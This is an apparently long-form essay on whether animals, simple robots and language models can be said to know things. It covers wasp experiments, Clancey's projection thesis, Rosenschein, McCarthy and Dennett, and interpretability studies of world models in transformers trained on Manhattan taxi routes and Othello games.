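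Another of Fabre's experiments gives a firmer result. A wasp of a related species had stored its prey, laid an egg on it and begun to seal the burrow. Fabre pushed the wasp aside, opened the burrow and took out the prey and the egg. The wasp went in, stayed for a few moments, came out and carefully sealed the empty burrow. Fabre wondered whether it was keeping the burrow for later use, so he looked again nearly a week later. The burrow was still sealed and empty.

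This wasp sealed its burrow with no egg in it, even after going inside. Anyone who had seen only the usual sealing would have said that the wasp was protecting its egg, which may be why the behaviour evolved. But attributing knowledge to the wasp on that basis was too generous, at least for this wasp at this stage of its work. The experiment doesn't show whether the wasp failed to notice that the egg was gone or noticed but couldn't change what it did next.

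### Experiments that show what a wasp does know

An experimenter can test whether a wasp learns anything from visiting its burrow by changing what is inside. Baerends did this with *Ammophila adriaansei*. The females look after several nests at once and bring each larva caterpillars over several days. Before a new round of deliveries, a female visits the nest without prey. Baerends used plaster nests so that he could count the caterpillars and add or remove them. The wasps adjusted their deliveries to the size of the larva and the number of caterpillars left, and a single visit influenced what they did for the rest of that day and even the next.

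This is good evidence because the contents of the nest changed what the wasp did, as the decisive fact does in a paired test. However, it concerns a separate visit, not the brief one a wasp makes after leaving its prey at the entrance.

Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, studied the same kind of visit in *Ammophila pubescens*. They offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps at their burrows. Before the inspection, 22 of 25 wasps refused the caterpillar. Afterwards, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. Oi and colleagues conclude that the wasps' decisions depend on what they learn inside. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a wasp that accepted food after every inspection, whatever it had found. Baerends's older experiment is more informative on this point, because Oi and colleagues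 varied when they offered the caterpillar but not what was in the nest.

Jeremy Field and colleagues tested longer-lasting memory in digger wasps on heathland in Surrey. According to the University of Exeter, the females can keep track of up to nine nests and usually feed their young in order of age. The nests are in bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other females, but only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to the wrong female's nest. The researchers also swapped the caterpillars that some females were about to store. Females given larger caterpillars waited longer before bringing more food to that nest, and started other offspring in the meantime. The wasps made more mistakes when they had more young or when a death changed the feeding order. Field says nobody yet knows how they do this.

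An experiment can also reveal what an animal knows by making it fail. *An 'instinct for learning'*, a history of research on how insects learn the way home, describes how the biologist Niko Tinbergen put a circle of pinecones around a wasp's nest and moved the circle after the wasp had left. When the wasp came back, it searched where the nest should have been relative to the pinecones. It had learned the nest's position from these landmarks and could not tell that someone had moved them.

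## Simple robots and the claim that their knowledge is the observer's description

Tinbergen had to watch where his wasps searched to infer what they had learned. The builder of a simple robot can list every part and rule in it, yet people still disagree about whether such a robot knows anything.

Imagine a small wheeled robot with a bumper at the front and an infrared sensor on its right side. The sensor shines a beam sideways and estimates the distance to the nearest surface from how much light comes back. Four rules control the wheels:

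1. If the surface is less than 10 centimetres away, steer slightly left.
2. If it is more than 20 centimetres away, steer slightly right.
3. If it is in between, go straight on.
4. If the bumper touches something, back up a little and turn left.

The robot has no map and doesn't store its last sensor reading. In an ordinary room it follows the walls, turns at the corners and goes out through the first open door it reaches. An onlooker will probably say that it knows where the wall is, and perhaps that it was looking for the way out.

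### Three points of view on one robot

Clancey argued that such statements conflate the assumptions the designer built in, the robot's interaction with its surroundings, and an observer's theory about the resulting pattern. He called this a frame-of-reference problem.

The designer of the wall-follower assumed that walls reflect infrared light, that the floor is flat and that doorways are wide enough to drive through. The four rules don't state these assumptions, but they work only where the assumptions are true. In the middle of a large empty hall, the sensor finds no surface, so the robot keeps steering right and drives in circles. The same rules produce wall-following only when there is a wall. "It follows walls" and "it is looking for the door" are the observer's theory, which summarises movements that the robot keeps no record of.

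Clancey asked where the knowledge was in several programs of the 1980s, and whether it belonged to the robot, the designer or the observer. In a conventional planner, the designer writes down regularities that an observer would notice and stores them in the robot's memory. Philip Agre's program played a video game in which the player kicks ice cubes at bees. Unlike a conventional planner, it used descriptions such as "the ice cube that the ice cube I just kicked will collide with" instead of a map. Which cube this refers to depends on what the program is doing. Clancey concluded that a representation need not be an objective picture of the world, but he granted that these long descriptions may do no more than ordinary variables.

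The artist Harold Cohen's program AARON drew people standing in gardens. It never planned a whole line in advance, but repeatedly compared the current state of the drawing with the goal state. Viewers saw figures arranged in depth, though AARON produced this effect by following simple rules for a flat surface, such as finding enough space, and kept no picture of the drawing in memory. A critic who admired the program's sense of depth would therefore be describing the drawing more than the program.

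### Brooks and the world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that a robot could often use the world in place of a model of it, because the robot could look again whenever it needed to. Robots like Shakey sensed their surroundings, updated an internal model and planned from it before moving. Brooks objected that this was slow, that mistakes in the model spoiled the plan, and that the surroundings could change before the robot acted.

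Brooks built his control systems in layers, each connecting sensors to motors and able to work without the layers above it. In an early robot, the lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from desks in the laboratory. Its arm reached out when its wheels had stopped, and its hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam between the fingers. If a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert took it, although nobody had written a rule about accepting things from people.

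An onlooker might say that Herbert knew someone was offering it a can. Brooks wrote in 1991 that only the observer attributes a central representation to such a robot. Clancey noted that Brooks built his circuits without stating the assumptions about objects in the world that they depended on. One such assumption was that anything between the fingers of Herbert's hand was worth holding.

The logical frame problem doesn't arise for the wall-follower. It stores no facts about the wall, so it needs no frame axiom that the wall stays put and has no record that becomes false when somebody moves the wall. But it can use only what its sensors detect at the moment. If somebody carries it to the middle of the hall, it has no way to head back to the wall.

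Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's group, built a robot called Toto that followed walls by reflex but also used sonar and a compass to recognise landmarks such as walls and corridors. Toto stored these landmarks and could return to one on request. A robot that stores landmarks faces the updating problem again, because moving a partition can make a stored landmark wrong.

### Rosenschein's definition

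Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, gave an exact sense in which a machine could know something without storing it as a sentence. Rosenschein defined knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings. A machine in state s carries the information that p if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state s. If m(w) is the machine's state in situation w, and W is the set of possible situations, then in w the machine carries the information that p exactly when

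p is true in every w′ in W for which m(w′) = m(w).

*Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a page from a 1994 survey of agent designs, describes software that built circuits with this kind of knowledge. In an example by Leslie Kaelbling, the programmer states that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The programmer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. If there is also an input bit 2 that is on whenever the sun is out, this circuit will do:

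output = bit 1 ∨ (previous output ∧ ¬bit 2)

The circuit has the same form as Reiter's successor state axiom, but it contains no sentence about the ground. A wire that feeds the output back into the circuit replaces the statement that wet ground stays wet. If a dry wind dries the ground overnight, the output stays on, because the programmer assumed that only the sun dries the ground.

The wall-follower's sensor depends on a similar assumption by the designer, that every wall is opaque. If this is true, the space beside the robot is clear whenever the sensor reads "far", so this reading carries the information that the space is clear. But if one wall has a glass panel reaching down to the floor, most of the infrared light passes through the panel, and the sensor reads "far" there too.

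| Situation | Sensor reading | Is the space beside the robot clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Painted wall 15 cm away | near | no |
| No surface within a metre | far | yes |
| Glass panel 15 cm away | far | no |

"Far" guarantees clear space if only the first two situations are possible, but not if the third is possible too. When the robot reaches the glass panel, it steers right, hits the glass, backs up, turns left and steers right again, bumping its way along. By Rosenschein's definition, it also no longer knows that the space is clear in places where it really is, because its state there is the same as it would be beside the glass. The robot loses this knowledge as soon as a glass panel counts as possible, even if it never meets one and nothing inside it has changed.

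The definition allows no exceptions. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, Teleos Research's report on a later project of Rosenschein's, describes extending the theory to probabilistic information. Under such an extension, "far" could still mean that clear space is very likely in a building with little glass.

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call this kind of knowledge external. The designer can use it to reason about a machine, but the machine can't answer questions with it. It also obeys a standard logic called S5, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, pointed out, and this has some odd results:

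- Whatever the machine knows is true, because the actual situation is one of those that the definition covers.
- The machine knows everything that follows from what it knows, because the consequences of p hold wherever p does.
- If the machine doesn't know p, it knows that it doesn't, because its ignorance is the same in every situation in which it has that state.

Under Rosenschein's definition, the wall-follower therefore knows every theorem of arithmetic and the exact limits of its own knowledge. Dennett's first robot, which had the bomb's position in memory, also knew that the bomb would come out with the wagon. The definition specifies what information a machine's state contains, but not whether the machine can find or use it, so it doesn't address the relevance problem.

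Fagin and colleagues also show how much a machine's knowledge depends on assumptions about the system. They imagine a robot, Alice, that doesn't know whether a fact is true. Alice does know that if it is true, another robot, Bob, knows it, and that if it is false, Bob doesn't know that it is false. If the fact is about the weather, and the robots exchange honest messages and never forget anything, Alice can't be in this position. But if the fact is that the line between them works, Alice can reach this position by sending Bob one message, because if the message arrives, Bob learns that the line works, and if it doesn't, Bob learns nothing.

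This makes knowledge only partly a matter of description. A designer who uses the definition has to choose which situations count as possible. The sensor's response to glass then determines what the reading guarantees, and the designer can be wrong about that. The designer can also choose the situations without relying on anyone's assumptions, for example by taking all the rooms in the building where the robot works. If none of them has glass walls, the reading carries its information whether or not anyone is watching.

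### The argument for the projection thesis

The projection thesis goes further than Rosenschein. Clancey doesn't set it out as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it like this:

1. The robot's sensor, rules and wheels, together with its surroundings, fully explain what it does.
2. This explanation mentions readings and steering, but not knowledge of walls.
3. The statement that the robot knows where the wall is uses an observer's concepts. Another observer could describe the same movements differently, for instance as avoiding open space.
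4. If an explanation of a thing's behaviour doesn't need a property, and whether the thing seems to have it depends on the observer's concepts, then the property belongs to the description and not to the thing.
5. So the knowledge belongs to the observer's description and not to the robot.

The first two premises are plausible for the wall-follower, at least if "readings" means only electrical signals. Most of the disagreement is about the other two.

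### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) defended attributing beliefs even to a thermostat, partly to provoke people who thought this was sloppy. He argued that saying a machine believes something is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine.

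McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gives it the goal of keeping the room OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. But different thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and the three beliefs describe what they have in common.

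A fault in McCarthy's own house shows the practical value of ascribing beliefs to machines. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. To find a fault like this, one has to distinguish a false belief from a failed action. Similarly, when a shared computer won't run someone's program, an engineer can ask whether the system believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up a quota, and can often check without knowing much about the system's inner workings.

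A defender of the projection thesis can reply that all this concerns only what is convenient for repairers. McCarthy agrees that people attribute beliefs to machines because of limits on what they can find out and calculate. He also concedes part of premise 3, since the words "too cold" belong to our language and not to the thermostat. But he doesn't accept that observers can therefore attribute any beliefs they like. A good set of beliefs has to be reasonably consistent, change sensibly with new information, and explain the machine's actions as ways of reaching its goals. It should also be economical, which rules out attributing beliefs to stones, because they do nothing that beliefs would explain.

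McCarthy compares this to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a solution is unique, but people almost never find two unless the message is very short. This helps explain why premise 3 seems so convincing for the wall-follower. Its behaviour is like a very short message, so "following the wall" and "avoiding open space" fit it almost equally well. Far fewer descriptions would fit a robot that could also return to the wall from across the room, warn people about it and plan a route around it.

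McCarthy would even say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because describing it this way would help a person fix it. The thermostat's state no longer affects the heating, so this knowledge doesn't consist only in what the thermostat does, although McCarthy's main reason for attributing the knowledge is still that doing so is useful.

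### Dennett and real patterns

Dennett held that a system has whatever beliefs reliably predict its behaviour, and he called this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the details more briefly than by listing them, even if the description has some errors.

This is an objection to premise 4. The observer chooses the concepts, but that choice doesn't make the predictions come true. "It knows where the wall is" correctly predicts that the robot will follow a curved wall it has never met. It also falsely suggests that the robot will go back to the wall if someone carries it a few metres away. "It steers right unless something is close on that side" is the better description because it predicts both the wall-following and the circles in the hall. Dennett can agree that the onlooker gave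 the wall-follower too much credit without agreeing that all such credit is projection, because the onlooker made a claim about the robot that new evidence has refuted.

One of McCarthy's arguments supports Dennett here. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a large enough pattern of cells can work as a computer. McCarthy imagines robots made of such cells that know the rule and the complete starting position. They could calculate what the other robots will do, but the calculation would take longer than the events themselves, so they would never catch up with the present. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would have to predict the others from their beliefs and purposes. If he is right, even creatures that know the complete physics of their world would need to describe each other in terms of beliefs and purposes.

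Dennett's view has more trouble with two systems that behave alike but work differently inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table too large to fit in the universe. Most people feel that such a machine would understand nothing, however well we could predict its replies by taking the intentional stance.

### Theories about what is inside

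Other philosophers look for knowledge in a system's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein survey the main theories of how such states represent things in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). On informational theories, a state has to carry information about something, as smoke does about fire. Jerry Fodor also required that the state help cause what the system does. On structural theories, the relations among internal states have to mirror the relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. On teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on its function. For example, toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and it represents such objects because responding to them helped earlier toads catch flies.

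The wall-follower meets some of these conditions. Its sensor reading varies with the distance to the wall and causes the steering, and the designer installed the sensor for that purpose. Premise 2 is false by these tests, because the explanation of the steering already includes a state that represents the distance to a surface. But a single distance doesn't mirror the layout of a room, so the robot has no representation of where the wall goes next. Toto's stored landmarks come closer to mirroring a layout.

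The theories also differ on how to describe the sensor's "far" reading near glass. By Rosenschein's strict definition, the reading carries no information about clear space if there may be glass. On a teleosemantic theory, its function is still to indicate clear space, so beside the glass it misrepresents the space as clear. The teleosemantic account is closer to how people talk about mistakes. A defender of the projection thesis can object that the wall-follower's sensor has this function only because a person gave it one.

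That reply is harder to make when nobody assigned the function directly. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network that gives a woman a credit score of 550, and ask what makes this number an assessment of her credit. The network's designers trained it on millions of old cases scored by human assessors, and with other data the same network could have learned to judge people's politics. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in such facts about the network's history and surroundings. If they are right, the number's meaning doesn't depend on who is reading the screen, although it still depends partly on the assessors whose scores were used in training.

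### Whether the argument applies to people

The argument applies to people as well as robots. Nerves, muscles and surroundings presumably explain everything a person does, and that explanation includes electrical signals but not knowledge of walls. One observer may say that a walker is keeping close to the wall, while another says he is keeping away from the traffic. If the premises show that the robot's knowledge belongs to an observer's description, they show the same about the walker's knowledge.

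The thesis that a system's knowledge exists only in an observer's description can be true of some systems but not of all. An observer who describes the robot must have beliefs, for instance that there is a wall and that the robot is beside it. If those beliefs also exist only in a description, somebody else must be giving that description, and the same question arises about that person. At some point there must be an observer whose beliefs don't depend on anyone else's description. Defenders of the thesis therefore need to explain what makes observers different.

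Clancey suggests that robots of that period differ from people in that they "react to sensors, but never perceive", because they never form new ways of seeing the world, as people do when they improvise music or put something into words for the first time. This ability may well be important, but knowing about a wall doesn't require it. Somebody who walks down a familiar corridor in the dark with one hand on the wall knows where the wall is without forming any new concepts. The more obvious difference is that the walker, unlike the robots, could let go of the wall, cross the corridor and come back.

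People also have the wall-follower's trouble with glass. In a well-known example that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of fake fronts that look just like barns from the road. Many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn, although they would agree that the driver knew this if there were no fakes nearby. What people know may therefore depend on which mistakes they could have made, but philosophers don't usually conclude that knowledge of barns exists only in other people's descriptions.

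### Beliefs and goals in language models

Language models don't fit easily into Clancey's three categories. Designers choose the network, the text and the training objective, but they don't program its concepts. The network's learning environment also consists mostly of sentences written by human observers, so a language model can itself produce the observer's description. For example, if asked about the wall-follower, it may well reply that the robot doesn't really know where the wall is.

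Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions. They look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act. Their evidence for representations comes partly from experiments that change a network's internal activity. For example, a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple" after the words "I ate these". If researchers change the state that seems to mark the plural, and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that state. Studies have found representations of grammatical number with such methods.

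Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1. From examples labelled only with northerly and easterly directions, GPT-3 could work out the southerly and westerly ones, and it could adapt when the researchers rotated the whole system. This is good evidence that its concepts of direction form a connected system, but only indirect evidence about what is inside the model, because it comes from the model's answers. Researchers who traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it activated possible rhyme words before it wrote the line leading up to them. There is also evidence that some networks contain internal maps.

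From evidence like this Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations of the world. They allow that Roomba vacuum cleaners may meet some of the same conditions to a lesser degree. (The company that makes Roombas is one that Brooks helped to found, and the early models followed walls without a map.)

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. A coding agent can divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the fault is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. But the user sets its goals, and it may begin each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in the wording of a request can also change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires.

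Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the different answers. The second reply needs more support, because almost any helpful answer fits the goal of pleasing the user. Testing it would require cases in which that goal and its rivals lead to different actions. Goldstein and Levinstein propose giving models the same games under many different prompts to see whether the models' plans stay the same.

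Chalmers wants to read beliefs and goals directly from the network. He proposes "thought logging", a running list of a system's judgments and goals. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and the resulting intention to make that move. Human psychology has nothing like this, but researchers can record everything a network computes.

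Finding the concepts that are active in a network isn't enough to determine what the system believes or is trying to do. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If it represents that a certain group of people often fails to get loans, this might be a belief about the world or an outcome it is trying to bring about.

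Current methods give only parts of such a log. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. This is strong evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, but not that it has any particular belief about it. In the same year, Jiahai Feng and colleagues used probes to recover whole statements, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a network's activity. One probe found the names, another found the countries, and a third determined which belonged together. But the researchers had to decide beforehand what kinds of fact to look for.

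Probes show that information is present in a system, but Chalmers also wants evidence that the system uses it, so he values experiments that change the system's activity. To train a probe, researchers also need to know which statements are true, which is easier in a small artificial world than in a real conversation. None of these methods can yet detect goals or degrees of confidence in a general way. A model's written reasoning comes in complete sentences, but it often omits or misstates what led to the answer.

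Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation may predict a system's behaviour better than one in terms of beliefs and goals, but he thinks both can be correct. He also thinks that beliefs and goals explain why the system acted and reveal similarities that the algorithm hides. This amounts to rejecting premise 4, since a property can be real even if another explanation doesn't mention it.

Suppose that a language model controls a kitchen robot, and someone tells it that the cup is now on the top shelf. Each view would accept different evidence that the robot knows this:

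| View | Evidence that the robot knows where the cup is |
|---|---|
| Clancey | It forms its own ways of distinguishing things in the kitchen, which its designers did not supply |
| Rosenschein | Its present state occurs only in situations where the cup is on the top shelf |
| McCarthy | The belief fits economically with its other beliefs and its goals, and helps people predict or repair it |
| Dennett | The belief predicts what it does in new situations better than simpler descriptions do |
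| Goldstein and Levinstein | An internal state tracks the cup and affects what the robot does, and its plans stay the same when someone rewords the message |
| Chalmers | Researchers can read the whole proposition from the network, and can tell a belief that the cup is there from a goal of putting it there |

These views can lead to different conclusions about the same robot. Huang and colleagues found that their probe of the Qwen3.5 models was often right about the effects of an action when the model's own answer was wrong. If the kitchen robot were like this, its state might contain the cup's new position while its gripper still went to the old shelf. That state could count as knowledge under Rosenschein's definition. Dennett would not count it, since an observer who attributed the belief to the robot would predict the wrong movement. Goldstein and Levinstein would ask why the state had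 no effect on the gripper.

The opposite case is harder for the projection thesis. Suppose that the robot finds the cup wherever anyone puts it, and that an engineer can send the robot to the wrong shelf by changing one internal state and back to the right one by restoring that state. Someone could insist that the words "top shelf" are ours, but McCarthy said the same about "too cold" and still said that the thermostat had a belief.

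## Language models trained on taxi routes and board games

Since 2022, researchers have run tests similar to the one with the kitchen robot, in which an engineer changes one internal state and watches what the machine does. They train small transformers on records from a simple world, such as a street map or a board game, instead of on ordinary text. Because the researchers know that world completely, they can check whether the network has formed a world model, an internal state that tracks how an environment is arranged and how actions change it.

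### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of taxi rides to generate routes on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a line of symbols for the start, the destination and the turns, which were compass directions such as "N" or "SW", followed by an end marker. They then trained transformers only to predict the next symbol, without giving them the map.

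There were three sets of routes. The first contained 2.9 million shortest routes. The second contained 31 million routes that were the shortest after the street lengths were randomly changed to account for traffic. The third contained 91 million random routes through the streets.

The transformers were small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, but they handled ordinary journeys well. For new pairs of start and destination, 96 to 99% of their routes were legal, meaning every turn followed an existing street. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. At any point in a journey, the turn with the highest probability was almost always legal, and a probe could usually identify the car's current intersection from the network's activity.

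Vafa and colleagues then interfered with the journeys, much as Fabre had interfered with the wasp. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one chosen at random. They always left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of journeys that remained legal.

| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% chance at each step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
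|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver with a street map would work out where the detour had led and plan a new route from there. The networks trained on shortest routes had no training examples in which a car strayed from its best route, and a few forced turns were enough to make them give directions along streets that don't exist. The network trained on random routes was much less affected by detours, but its share of legal journeys still fell to 51% when Vafa and colleagues replaced three turns in four with the legal turn it rated least likely.

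Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that this last network's routes implied. They had the network produce 6,400 journeys and wrote a program that drew streets to fit them, keeping the real intersections and adding a false street only when a journey didn't fit the true ones. The result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. Scattered mistakes would not explain this, because when the researchers randomly changed turns in correct journeys, at the network's own error rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

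### Two measures on a map of three junctions

A simple example shows how a network can choose legal turns nearly all the time without keeping track of where the car is. A one-way ring road runs from junction A to B to C and back to A, and a short cut runs from A to C. A driver can always go "on" round the ring but can take the "cut" only at A.

Suppose every route starts at A, and a network always gives "on" the highest probability. It also gives "cut" a probability of 10% whenever the number of moves so far is even.

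| Route from A | Where it ends | Is the short cut legal there? | Does the network allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | A | yes | no |
| cut, on | A | yes | yes |
| on, on | C | no | yes |

The usual test checks only whether the move with the highest probability is legal. Here that move is always "on", which is always legal, so the network scores 100%, even though its predictions depend only on whether the number of moves is odd or even.

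Vafa and colleagues proposed two measures that would detect it. Compression tests whether a network allows the same continuations after routes that lead to the same place. The first two routes in the table both end at A, but the network allows the short cut after only one of them. Distinction tests whether a network allows different continuations after routes that lead to different places. The last two routes end at A and C, yet the network allows the short cut after both.

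Distinguishing two positions may require looking several moves ahead. B and C have the same legal move, "on". From C it leads to A, where the driver can take the short cut, but from B it leads to C, where the driver can't. The sequence "on, cut" therefore distinguishes C from B, although no single move does. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that such a sequence exists whenever two positions differ in what can follow.

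In some worlds these sequences are very long. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A move is legal if its column has room. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The taxi networks trained on the two kinds of shortest route scored 0.10 and 0.05 on compression, where a perfect score is 1, and the network trained on random routes scored 0.50. The first two also found less than a quarter of the continuations that distinguish two places, while the third found essentially all of them. The set of random routes was the largest, but size alone probably doesn't explain the better scores, since the second set was ten times as large as the first and gave no better results. Unlike shortest routes,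 random routes include bad turns and what happens after them.

Large language models of the time had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 could still accept different further clues after each.

An observer who had seen only ordinary journeys would have said that all three taxi networks knew the streets of Manhattan. The detours support much of the projection thesis for the two networks trained on shortest routes, since most of that knowledge was in the observer's description. The third network's behaviour is harder to interpret. It handled most detours and told places apart almost perfectly, yet its routes implied a street layout that could not exist.

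### The board inside Othello-GPT

Two years earlier, in *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had looked inside a network trained on Othello games instead of relying on its answers. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can change many of those colours.

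The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as A4 and H6, and learned to predict the next move. Nothing in its input indicated that the squares formed a grid or that discs had colours. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues trained another version after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on games absent from its training data, so it could not have been repeating games from memory.

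They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, and it misclassified more than 20% of squares. A slightly more complex kind misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with roughly 25% on an untrained network.

Finally, Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this internal board to predict moves. Partway through a game, they adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its computation. If it does use the internal board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, its predictions wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 when the unadjusted network's predictions were checked against the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases,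 with boards that no legal game can produce, the adjusted network's average was 0.06.

### Why altering the board is better evidence than reading it

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the network works. In Othello, the list of moves determines the board. If Othello-GPT only stored the moves, a powerful enough probe could calculate the board from them, even though the network had not. The untrained network is a useful check because it also preserves some information about the moves, and the probe did far worse there. Even if the network does represent the board, that representation could be a by-product with no effect on its predictions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that, for this kind of reason, probes can make an unsound world model look sound.

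When researchers altered the internal board, they left the list of moves the same and tried to change only the state that seems to represent one square. The model's predictions became the legal moves for the altered board. If the predictions had come from remembered games, or directly from the list, they should have stayed the same or become nonsense. The impossible boards are the most convincing cases, because no game in the training set could have shown which moves are legal on them.

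In Millière and Buckner's terms, a probe tests the information condition, and an intervention such as this one tests the use condition. Interventions also have weaknesses. Researchers still need a probe or something like it to decide what to change, and the change may disturb other things, so they should check that random changes don't have the same effect. An intervention on one square also gives little evidence about whether the network's representation of the whole board is consistent.

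The linear probes had done poorly partly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe could recover the state of the board if it instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This makes sense because the network has to predict moves for both sides, and each prediction depends on which discs belong to the player about to move.

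The researchers could choose either description, but the simple probe worked with only one of them. A defender of the projection thesis could point out that the observers had begun by describing the network in their own terms, but the experiment showed which terms fit. Together with the altered boards, this is strong evidence against the projection thesis in the case of Othello-GPT. The best explanation of its moves has to mention an internal state that stands for the board.

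### A second look inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, applied these methods to the taxi network that had produced the impossible map. They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection. By comparing the activity at any moment with these averages, they identified the car's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections.

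The researchers also tested cases where the car was one turn away from its destination. They replaced the car's position inside the network with that of another intersection, also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would be right from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the replacement was a random intersection.

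To look for streets, Beckmann and colleagues put the state for one intersection into the network, gave the network a turn to make, and checked which intersection's state grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 77% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93%. The network therefore contained a good map of Manhattan and used it.

Most of its illegal turns happened because it lost track of its position on that map. The network has to fit more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its activity, so their states overlap. When the signal for the car's true position is weak, the state for another intersection can be stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. The signal was especially weak when the car had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. This hardly ever happened in training, where routes typically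 began nine moves from the destination, while the journeys behind the impossible map typically began 32 moves away.

Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the journeys in that test still failed.

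They also found that a poor compression score does not necessarily mean that a network has confused two places. They tested 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and could read the correct intersection from the network after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The failures came from the continuations, which took the car on long, unusual journeys where the network tends to lose its place. Moving the destination farther away lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, but the network's position at the end of each initial route was still almost always correct.

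Millière and Buckner suggest another test of whether a state represents something. When the system makes a mistake, the state should be wrong in a matching way, and correcting the state should correct the mistake. The taxi network meets this test at least some of the time. In about a quarter of its illegal turns, the state for a similar but wrong intersection was the most active, and removing that state eliminated about 55% of the probability the network assigned to illegal turns. In these cases the network misrepresented the car's position, which would not be possible if it had no representation of that position.

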